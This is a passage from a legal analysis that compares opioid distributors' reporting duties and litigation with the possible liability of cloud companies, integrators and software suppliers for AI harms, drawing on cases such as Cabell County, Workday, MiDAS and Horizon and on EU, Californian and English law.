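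That 2017 case concerned Masters Pharmaceutical, which had sold oxycodone to eight pharmacies. The DEA believed Masters knew or should have known that the pharmacies were diverting drugs. The court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters' registration, which ended its business in controlled substances, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. In 2018 Congress wrote the reporting duty into the Act itself.

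The duty leaves a lot to the distributor's judgment. According to DEA guidance from January 2023, neither the Act nor the regulations limit how many pills a pharmacy may order. Many distributors set their own monthly limits, and the agency plays no part in setting them.

### What the distributors could see in Cabell County

Huntington, West Virginia, lies mostly in Cabell County. By 2017 more than 10% of city and county residents were or had been addicted to opioids. Between 2001 and 2018 drug overdoses killed 1,151 people in the county, and 1,002 of those deaths involved opioids. In 2017 the city and the county sued McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), which together distribute about 90% of the country's prescription opioids.

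The appeals court put shipments to the area between 2006 and 2014 at 122.1 pills per resident. This must be a yearly average, because a nine-year total of 122.1 per resident would come to fewer than 20 million pills, and the plaintiffs counted more than 127 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025). That is enough for one resident in six to take two pills a day for nine years.

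All three companies set monthly limits for each pharmacy and held any order that went over. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months. McKesson also based its limits on the pharmacy's own past purchases. Cardinal set the limit at four times the average for pharmacies of a similar size.

A limit based on a customer's own past orders rises as those orders grow, so a customer can order far more over time without exceeding it. If AmerisourceBergen recalculated its limit every month, a pharmacy whose orders rose by 20% a month would never have reached it, though after a year it would have been ordering almost nine times as much. Cardinal's method would have caught that pharmacy, but not a region where all pharmacies' orders were rising together.

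The companies also raised the limits when pharmacies got close to them. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned some pharmacies that they were near their limits, so they could ask for an increase before "a bunch of orders" went to the DEA. McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic". Between 2007 and 2011 one Cabell County pharmacy placed 775 orders above its AmerisourceBergen limit, and the company reported 16 of them.

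The distributors did not dispute that they also had access to data that would have identified doctors who prescribed unusually large numbers of opioid pills. In a given year, 1% of the county's prescribers accounted for more than 40% of the pills. One doctor, Deleno Webb, prescribed more than 14 million pills between 1997 and 2017, an average of more than 1,800 a day. Another, Philip Fisher, prescribed more than 10 million by 2012. Both eventually lost their licences. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list that included both names.

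Considerable evidence also favoured the companies. They had shown their monitoring systems to the DEA, which did not object to the design. They employed large compliance teams, and Cardinal's staff testified that they looked into each request for a higher limit. A former DEA investigator testifying for the plaintiffs offered six other formulas for flagging orders, but the trial judge found none convincing. The plaintiffs could show that a great many pills had arrived, but they could not show how many the companies should have held back.

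### The $21 billion settlement

State and local governments had filed thousands of suits against companies in the opioid supply chain. The three distributors' agreement, dated July 2021, resolved most of the claims against them. The distributors will pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025), and the first payments came in May 2022. If they paid the full amount in equal yearly installments, the deal would be equivalent to paying about $13.6 billion up front, assuming a 5% annual return.

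The national opioid settlements generally require governments to spend most of the money, often 85% or more, on dealing with the crisis, such as through addiction treatment or medicine that reverses overdoses. People who became addicted, and the families of people who died, benefit only if these programmes reach them.

The companies must also change how they work for ten years, until about April 2032. The terms are in an exhibit to the agreement, *Injunctive Relief* (2022):

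- **Limits.** Each company must base a pharmacy's limits on data, including its ordering history and that of pharmacies in similar regions. Only compliance staff may set or change them.
- **Sales.** Sales staff may not earn commissions based on revenue targets for controlled drugs, and they must not lose pay when compliance staff cut off a customer.
- **Oversight.** A committee that includes senior executives must report to the board every quarter, and the board must record in its minutes that it reviewed the report.

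AmerisourceBergen (2022) told customers that it would flag more orders, and would automatically cancel and report the ones it flagged. (Some pharmacies reportedly became reluctant to order a medicine used to treat addiction.)

The settlement also created a data clearinghouse, independent of the distributors, that is supposed to give all three companies and state regulators combined figures on where drugs are going and how often. Suppose each distributor lets a pharmacy buy 10,000 pills a month. If the pharmacy buys 9,000 from each, it gets 27,000 pills and no distributor sees anything unusual. The DEA runs a central system for suspicious-order reports, but that doesn't help if nobody flags the orders.

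The clearinghouse can also collect details of individual prescriptions, including the drug, the quantity, the method of payment, the doctor's name, and a code and postal district for each patient. An analyst could use these details to spot a doctor like Webb even if his patients used a dozen pharmacies. AmerisourceBergen expected the clearinghouse to start about a year after the settlement took effect.

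### Two trial rulings for the distributors

Cabell County and Huntington stayed out of the national deal because they hoped to win more on their own, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*. The state of West Virginia had earlier settled with the distributors for $73 million. The city and county wanted about $2.5 billion for a 15-year plan of treatment, prevention and other help.

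The plaintiffs' only claim was public nuisance, so they had to prove an unreasonable interference with a public right. Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses without a jury in 2021 and ruled for the distributors on every element in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of drugs, and worried that extending it would "invite litigation against any product with a known risk of harm". He also found that the companies had acted reasonably, and that doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted drugs had broken the chain of causation. He rejected the plaintiffs' $2.5 billion plan because it would have paid to address the effects of addiction instead of stopping the distributors' conduct.

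Faber's ruling depended heavily on how he read the duty, which he thought only required distributors to avoid supplying pharmacies that were effectively part of the illegal market. A few weeks earlier, a West Virginia state judge handling similar suits had stressed the duty to identify and report suspicious orders (West Virginia Judiciary, 2022).

In October 2025 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, unanimously threw out Faber's judgment. They held that the duty applies to every order, because much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy is practically a drug dealer. This mattered because a plaintiff can show that conduct was unreasonable either by having a judge weigh its usefulness against the harm, as Faber had done, or by showing that it was unlawful. If the distributors had broken the reporting rules, that weighing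 might have been unnecessary.

The judges also held that a doctor's overprescribing would not excuse a distributor that could have foreseen it, and that a court can order a company to pay for treatment programmes. They did not find the distributors liable, but told Faber to reconsider the case, taking into account the raised limits and the unreported orders.

Faber did so and ruled for the distributors again in November 2026 (Jenkins, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, 2026). He found that most of the pills came from "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" by doctors who were following the medical standards of the time. Distributors received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions. Faber also said the plaintiffs' case came down to the number of pills (Beck, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’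 judge rules*, 2026).

Faber's point about bulk orders is hard to reconcile with the companies' access to data that would have exposed the most extreme prescribers. But his point about volume was reasonable. If most prescriptions were honest, a distributor that blocked every large order would have kept medicine from people in pain, and somebody had to show which orders did not fill honest prescriptions.

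The communities' lawyer, Paul Farrell, said they would appeal. News that Cardinal and McKesson had settled with them for $38 million came on 8 December 2026, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Huntington, Cabell Settle Opioid Lawsuit With 2 Distributors* (2026). Dickerson (2026), in *Huntington, Cabell reach $38M opioid settlement with Cardinal, McKesson*, describes the settlement as proposed. Cencora is the only one of the three distributors without a deal.

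### Ohio and Oklahoma

Two state supreme courts have been less receptive to nuisance claims than the Fourth Circuit. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson. It said that Oklahoma courts had for a century limited public nuisance to crimes, physical damage to property, and activities that made property uninhabitable, and that selling a legal product was none of these. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that a state product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. Two Ohio counties had won about $650 million from pharmacy chains on such a claim.

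The Fourth Circuit decided that neither ruling controlled its own case, because both courts interpreted their own states' statutes and West Virginia has no similar one. It also noted that courts elsewhere disagree. A federal judge in San Francisco found Walgreens liable for contributing to the city's opioid epidemic, and judges in Alaska and Washington State let nuisance claims proceed. In *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond* (2025), Abney and Kalas, two lawyers in private practice, say they think courts have mostly been sceptical of using public nuisance this way.

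An AI case would raise the same disagreements. Under Ohio's rule, plaintiffs who persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, as Garcia argued, would get a product liability claim but might lose a nuisance claim over its sale. A company that only rents out computers could argue that it sells a service, but then the Ohio ruling might not protect it from a nuisance claim. Few harms from AI would fit the Oklahoma court's definition of a nuisance.

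The 1,000 benefits claimants would have trouble proving a nuisance even in West Virginia, where it must affect "an indefinite number of persons", because the agency has a list of exactly whom it harmed. If the state sued instead, it would be asking a cloud company to pay for harm done by the state's own agency.

### Why companies with good defences paid

The distributors' defences looked weaker in July 2021 than they do now. Faber had not yet decided the Huntington case, the Oklahoma and Ohio supreme courts had not ruled, and judges had been rejecting the distributors' arguments at early stages for two years. A July 2022 order published by the West Virginia Judiciary lists several of these early rulings, including Faber's refusal in April 2021 to end the Huntington case without a trial.

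The number of suits also gave the distributors a reason to settle. Suppose a company faces 50 cases and has a 90% chance of winning each. It has about a 0.5% chance of winning them all and should expect to lose five. If each loss costs $1 billion, paying up to $5 billion to settle them all makes sense, even though the company would probably win any given case. Because nuisance law differs from state to state, a win in Oklahoma did little for the distributors in Ohio. The settlement also barred the governments that joined it from bringing later claims over the same drugs.

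Companies still in the litigation describe the same pressure. In August 2026, firms that manage drug benefits for insurers complained to an appeals court that a judge had forced them to "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years hundreds of cases", according to Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*.

Even a clear win doesn't remove the incentive to settle. The $38 million that Cardinal and McKesson agreed to pay is about 1.5% of the $2.5 billion the communities sought. Settling was therefore worthwhile if an appeal had even a 1.5% chance of making the two companies pay the full amount, before counting legal fees. The distributors also settled with Oklahoma in 2022, after its highest court had rejected the nuisance theory (Oklahoma Attorney General, *Distributors Oklahoma Settlement Agreement*, 2022). That ruling concerned a manufacturer, and the state might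 have tried other claims, but the settlement suggests that the distributors paid as much to avoid the risk of further litigation as because they were at fault.

The $21 billion settlement is therefore weak evidence that a court would have held the distributors liable, and weaker evidence that a court would hold a cloud company liable. It is better evidence that a supplier will pay when thousands of governments can all rely on the same legal duty. A single family suing a host over a chatbot puts much less pressure on it to settle.

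### Drug distributors and cloud companies compared

| | Drug distributor | American cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Must register with the DEA and may sell controlled drugs only to registered businesses | Needs no special licence, and nor do its customers |
| Duty to report | Must report suspicious orders and hold them back | No general duty to report dangerous customers |
| Data on each order | Drug, quantity and date | Computing used, often without knowing what for |
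| Danger of the product | Addictive, and listed as such in law | Usually harmless, depending on the model and its use |
| Traceable injury | Deaths known, but hard to link to one shipment | Sometimes very well recorded, sometimes invisible |

The comparison fails on licensing. The DEA can end a distributor's business in controlled drugs without proving that it harmed any particular patient, as it did with Masters. No American agency has that power over a cloud company's AI business. Licensing also saves distributors some work in vetting customers, because a pharmacy's registration shows that a regulator has at least reviewed the pharmacy. Under know-your-customer rules, a cloud company would learn who its customer is, but not whether anyone has judged the customer fit to run a claims-checking agent.

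The reporting duty is probably the biggest legal difference between drug distributors and AI suppliers, and the easiest difference for a legislature to remove. If the benefits agency's cloud company ignores 200 tribunal decisions, American courts will probably treat that as a mere failure to act, but if a statute required the company to report them, ignoring them would itself be a breach. The suits against the distributors got as far as they did because the plaintiffs could point to a rule that applied to each order and a list of orders that went unreported.

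Computing use is weaker evidence of harm than opioid orders are. Data still looks like the best match between the two industries, since a cloud company meters its customers at least as precisely as a distributor counts pills. But a small pharmacy that suddenly orders nine times as many opioids is probably either badly run or supplying addicts, while a company that suddenly uses nine times as much computing may just have a popular app. In the benefits case, suppose the agent reads 40,000 files a month. It would use about the same amount of computing whether it wrongly stopped 100 payments or 1,800, so a usage limit would not detect the difference.

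Usage is more informative about large-scale deliberate misuse. A new customer that rents many machines, pays with a stolen card and makes thousands of automated calls looks a bit like a suspicious pharmacy. A customer could divide this work among three cloud companies, just as a pharmacy could divide its orders among three distributors. A clearinghouse might catch this.

Of the differences between opioids and AI, the danger of the product is the hardest to remove by legislation. A chemist can test whether a pill contains oxycodone, and the result is the same in every pharmacy. How dangerous a model is depends on its safeguards, the tools it can use and the person using it. The analogy fits companies that offer particular models better than those that only rent out machines. A model that can break into computer networks is closer to a controlled drug than a customer-service chatbot is, but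 a rented chip is the same whatever runs on it.

The benefits claimants could trace their injuries more easily than the people of Huntington could. If the agent logged its decisions, each stopped payment would have a case number and a date, so the claimants could connect the system to the harm without an epidemiologist. Victims of AI-assisted fraud often have a much harder time, because they may never learn that AI was involved. But a log only records what the agent did, and the claimants would still have to show that the cloud company should have done something about it.

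### What a law would have to add

A reporting law for AI would first need a narrow trigger. "Orders of unusual size" works reasonably well for opioids because order size is related to harm. For AI, lawmakers would do better to list events that a company can recognise, such as a tribunal's finding that a system wrongly cut off a claimant, or a bank's complaint that a customer's machines are running a fraud. They would also have to list the systems and models the law covers, and keep that list up to date.

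A law should not let companies set their own limits and then raise them whenever a customer gets close. Cloud companies also have usage limits, and they routinely raise them on request when selling computing. The distributors' settlement takes this decision away from sales staff, which seems worth copying for any limit meant to protect the public. A law would also need to name an agency to receive the reports and pay for people to read them. Distributors sent the DEA few reports, but an agency that received thousands about harmless customers might not do any better.

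The law must also settle what the company has to do after it reports. A distributor can hold back one opioid order and still ship the pharmacy's antibiotics. If a cloud company can only switch off everything, requiring it to withhold service could stop valid payments along with wrongful refusals. The law might instead require the cloud company to notify the agency and the integrator, and require the integrator to remove the AI agent's power to stop payments until someone has tested the agent.

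A clearinghouse for AI would be harder to justify than one for opioids. Drug distributors share a list of controlled products and a standard unit, the pill. AI companies have neither, and a database of what every customer does with its AI would contain trade secrets and a lot of private information. A shared list of customers that companies had cut off for fraud would be much less intrusive, if customers could challenge mistaken entries.

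Even all this might not help the victims. The Cabell County plaintiffs could point to a licensed industry, a duty to report, data on every order, an addictive product and more than 1,000 deaths. They still lost at trial twice, largely because they could not persuade Faber that the distributors' conduct, rather than honest prescribing, had caused the volume of pills. To help victims recover damages, a legislature could let courts presume that a missing report would have prevented the harm unless the company proves otherwise. In the benefits case, the cloud company would then have to show that the agency would have kept stopping valid payments even if a regulator had known about the 200 tribunal decisions. That might be easy if the agency had already ignored the tribunals, and the claimants would then be left with a claim against the integrator.

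## When an integrator is treated as the maker of the system

The benefits claimants usually have their strongest claim against the integrator. A cloud company rents the same machines to everyone and a consultancy leaves the final decision to its client, but an integrator knows which agency will use the system and what for. It often decides what data the agent reads, the confidence threshold for stopping a payment, and whether a caseworker sees the file first. It can also test the agent on the agency's old cases before launch, so it cannot easily argue that the errors those cases would have revealed were unforeseeable.

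An integrator's best defence is that the client made the choices. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a software supplier may escape liability for a defect that came from the client's specifications. The supplier is also less exposed if the client substantially changed the software after buying it. The cases therefore depend largely on who chose the rule that caused the harm.

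Close involvement counts against a supplier. After hackers stole guests' data from the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge found that Accenture owed the guests its own duty of care, IAPP reports. Accenture had spent years installing and maintaining the security systems that failed. The ruling came early in the case, before trial.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday develops its own software, but like an integrator, it sits between the organisation that makes a decision and the person affected by it.

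American employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not recruit anyone, but she let the case proceed on the theory that it was an agent. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The plaintiff, Mobley, had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet might, from software that takes part in the hiring decision.

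The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice rejects far more people from a protected group without a good enough business reason. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Workday knew about or intended this effect, which makes these claims much easier to prove than aiding and abetting, where knowledge is usually the hardest element.

Such claims can also cover very large groups. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination. The claim was expected to cover millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Preliminary approval lets the plaintiffs notify possible members, and the judge can still break up the group later.

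Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). Her ruling of 22 June matters more for other suppliers. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she rejected this because California's highest court decided in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She also held that people living outside California can use the state's law if Workday did the screening from its headquarters there.

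If that reasoning holds, someone who was rejected for 100 jobs can sue the one company that screened all 100 applications, without first proving that each employer broke the law.

No one has yet proved that the tools discriminate, and the law firm Duane Morris points out that the June order was not a decision on the merits. Workday says that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, and that its products leave decisions to people. The first reply only partly answers a disparate impact claim, since software can pick up on proxies for these traits, such as a career break for medical treatment. The second could defeat the whole theory, because the customers delegated nothing if recruiters really did make the decisions.

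In 2019 a federal judge in Connecticut refused to dismiss a housing discrimination suit against CoreLogic, which sold software that screened tenants for criminal records. IAPP presented the ruling as a sign that suppliers could no longer avoid liability by blaming their customers, because the judge had rejected CoreLogic's argument that landlords alone controlled the criteria. But after a trial in 2023, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims, largely because the landlord had chosen the filters and made the decision. A judge could reach the same result for Workday after reviewing the evidence.

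The agency theory also applies only under statutes that mention agents. The benefits claimants could use a similar theory only if the agent's errors fell mainly on a protected group.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The real case closest to the benefits agency example began in October 2013, when Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Over the next two years it produced tens of thousands of fraud accusations, most of them wrong.

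Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. A later, fuller review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

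The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS worked. Judge David Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed decision rules known as logic trees. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did anyone who picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take the debt out of tax refunds and wages.

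Another rule, income spreading, divided a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, her earnings come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working in the weeks when she claimed to have no income.

Patti Jo Cahoo missed an online questionnaire that she says she never saw. The agency billed her $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. She and four others sued several agency officials and the contractors behind the system. Two contractors remained in the case by 2020:

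- CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped write the tender for the system, advised the agency on fraud and then managed the project.
- FAST Enterprises, a software company, adapted its existing product into MiDAS, connected it to the agency's work, trained the staff and maintained it.

The plaintiffs relied on a federal civil rights law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, had proposed using this law against companies that sell AI to governments, calling it an underexplored way to hold them accountable. The right at issue was due process, which requires the state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property.

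The contractors blamed the agency, but in 2021 Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that a jury could find both responsible (*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). Under Sixth Circuit law, a company can be liable even if someone else made the final decision, as long as that decision was a foreseeable result of what the company did.

Lawson found the case against the consultancy, CSG, easier than the case against the integrator, FAST. CSG had recommended income spreading and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to accuse people of fraud. The tender it helped write required a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". Lawson thought it natural for an agency to adopt the advice it had hired an expert to give. He found FAST's arguments "more compelling", because FAST may have had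 little control over the policies it programmed. The agency had supplied the logic trees, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them.

FAST lost anyway, for three reasons. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the questionnaires, so that was a question for a jury. FAST had also contracted to produce letter templates that met legal delivery requirements, and it had told the state that its system would comply with state and federal law. Finally, Lawson rejected the argument that FAST had followed instructions in good faith, because state law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program did not qualify as a representative.

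The evidence on CSG was mixed, because it had also advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer and to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. The agency ignored both suggestions. Lawson's two opinions are hard to reconcile on CSG's advice. In 2020 he wrote that CSG had not recommended relying purely on automation, but in 2021 he treated its advice in favour of full automation as a point against the company. The best explanation is probably that the tender called for automation, while CSG's written advice did not.

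### How the Michigan cases ended

The agency paid most of the money. By 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million. The state settled a separate class action for $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The federal case shrank instead, because Lawson refused to let Cahoo's group sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused and dismissed one of the five individual claims. In June 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the two remaining agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the same court had let the claim proceed on the assumption that MiDAS cut off benefits without warning. By 2023 the evidence showed that the four plaintiffs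 still in the case had already stopped receiving benefits, and had received notices months or years before the agency took any money.

That ruling did not cover the contractors, who cannot claim qualified immunity. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at the time, and no court appears to have held either company liable since. The 2023 ruling left open whether the notices were unconstitutional, but its account of the facts would help the contractors at trial.

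In the benefits case, if both the agency and its officials are immune, the contractors could be the only defendants left, which gives an integrator a reason to worry about its client's conduct. But the loss of the class action removed most of that pressure in Michigan. If each of the four plaintiffs won $100,000, the total would be less than 1% of what MiDAS cost, not counting their lawyers' fees, which a losing defendant in a civil rights case usually has to pay.

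### Fujitsu and the Post Office

From 1999 the UK Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software built and run by a Fujitsu-owned company, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon's figures, and others went bankrupt trying to repay money that had never been missing.

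In 2019 the High Court found that the software contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version could produce errors, and that some staff at both companies knew of faults in its successor. The Post Office had nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The volume covered the human cost and compensation, and left who was to blame for later.

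Fujitsu did more than supply Horizon. Its engineers maintained the system for years and knew of particular faults, and some gave evidence for the Post Office in court. Yet when 555 subpostmasters sued as a group, they sued the Post Office, with which they had contracts. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. By mid-2025 the government had paid victims more than £1 billion. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but it wanted to wait for the inquiry before agreeing an amount. By the end of 2025 it had paid nothing towards compensation, although the Post Office had paid it more than £2 billion for Horizon.

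One reason may be that English law, like American law, rarely lets people recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company they had no dealings with. Some victims are testing that limit. In 2025 Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office had bankrupted over a shortfall of about £25,000, was suing both companies.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

The European Union has written down when an integrator becomes responsible for someone else's system. The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. For high-risk systems these include managing risks, checking the quality of data, keeping logs, making human oversight possible and testing accuracy. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party takes over these duties if it does one of the following:

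1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract can divide the duties differently.)
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk afterwards.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

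Integrators are most likely to miss the third trigger, because it needs no technical change. A firm that buys a general document reader and sets it to decide who keeps their benefits has changed the tool's purpose, even if it leaves the software untouched. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that ignores such a warning takes on all the provider's duties without a right to that help.

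An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, meaning it trains the model further on new examples, may also become the provider of the modified model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25. Few integrators will come close to it, so a firm can be the provider of the benefits system without being the provider of the model inside it.

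These duties, including those in Article 25, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as public benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

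### The new Product Liability Directive

Fines don't compensate injured people, so someone harmed in Europe would rely on the revised Product Liability Directive. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) presents the two EU laws and the British approach as examples of different regulatory philosophies. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

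The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. A cloud company that hosts a model might be supplying a related service, but the text doesn't settle this.

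A victim can sue any of these, without proving carelessness:

- the manufacturer, which includes anyone who puts their own name on the product
- the maker of a defective component, if the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use, and it made the product defective
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service
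- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and failing them the company that stores and ships the product.

Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable too if they fail to identify one of these parties within a month. Parties responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable for it, and they cannot contract out of their liability to the victim.

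For software, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant safety rules. If there is no such threshold, the modification must create or increase a danger and change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. A component maker has a defence if the fault came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. This defence resembles the American component-part rule that allowed Garcia's claim against Google to proceed.

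The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. So although the AI Act itself gives no right to damages, a court might presume that an integrator's system was defective because the integrator skipped its duties under Article 25.

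The Directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. A person can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for a missed payment. For other claims, the victim must rely on national law, because the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI and negligence in 2025.

### California and England

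Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Modified" plainly covers an integrator that fine-tunes a model, but the law doesn't mention firms that only host or recommend one.

The change is probably small. FAST had made a version of the same argument, that MiDAS was not a "person" anyone could sue. Lawson rejected it in 2021, quoting the Sixth Circuit's reply to agency officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) that MiDAS "did not create itself". Under the California law, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company.

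England has no equivalent statute. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, predicts that judges will extend existing law case by case. According to the blog Robolawyer (2026), the consultation draft defines "application developers" as those who design, build, deploy, operate or maintain applications, including applications built on fine-tuned models. That definition covers most integrators.

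The statement's main example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its maker may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The benefits agent fits this description if caseworkers see a score without the reasons behind it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thinks that a developer is more likely to be liable if its system is more autonomous.

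A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes a suggestion that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to punish good behaviour. The firm replies that there would be more injuries if a developer issued no updates and, if a court found a duty anyway, a stronger case that the developer had been careless. That answers the objection for an integrator with many users, who will eventually complain, but is less convincing for one that has finished a single project and wants to move on.

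Application developers are also in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Because the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed, claims fall on the firm that chose how to use the model, and that firm may be unable to recover much from its supplier. A judge may also draw inferences against a company that failed to keep logs.

But the statement would give the benefits claimants little direct help. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that it leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. The statement's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so neither MiDAS nor Horizon would qualify. Such systems still fall under the ordinary law of negligence but not under strict liability, though the Law Commission is reviewing the status of pure software.

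### Raw materials and components

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts borrow from the product liability rules on suppliers of raw materials and components, such as the component-part rule in *Garcia*. Under these rules, a steel mill is generally not liable when a customer makes a defective ladder, because steel has many uses and the ladder maker knows more about ladders.

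The article lists several factors for AI:

- how expert each company is
- when in the system's life it would be most efficient to add safety measures
- the setting in which the deployer uses the system
- whether the supplier should have foreseen that use and its risks
- how far each company took part in what caused the harm.

For a faulty claims-checking agent, most of these factors point towards the integrator. The integrator knew the setting, could foresee the use, and could test the agent with little effort. Expertise is less clear, because the developer understands the model better and the agency understands benefits law better.

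The comparison with steel is weaker when a developer serves its model over the internet, because the developer can still watch for trouble, change the model or cut off access, while a steel mill loses control of its steel once it ships. The comparison fits better when the integrator downloads and runs the model itself.

### The benefits agency, twice

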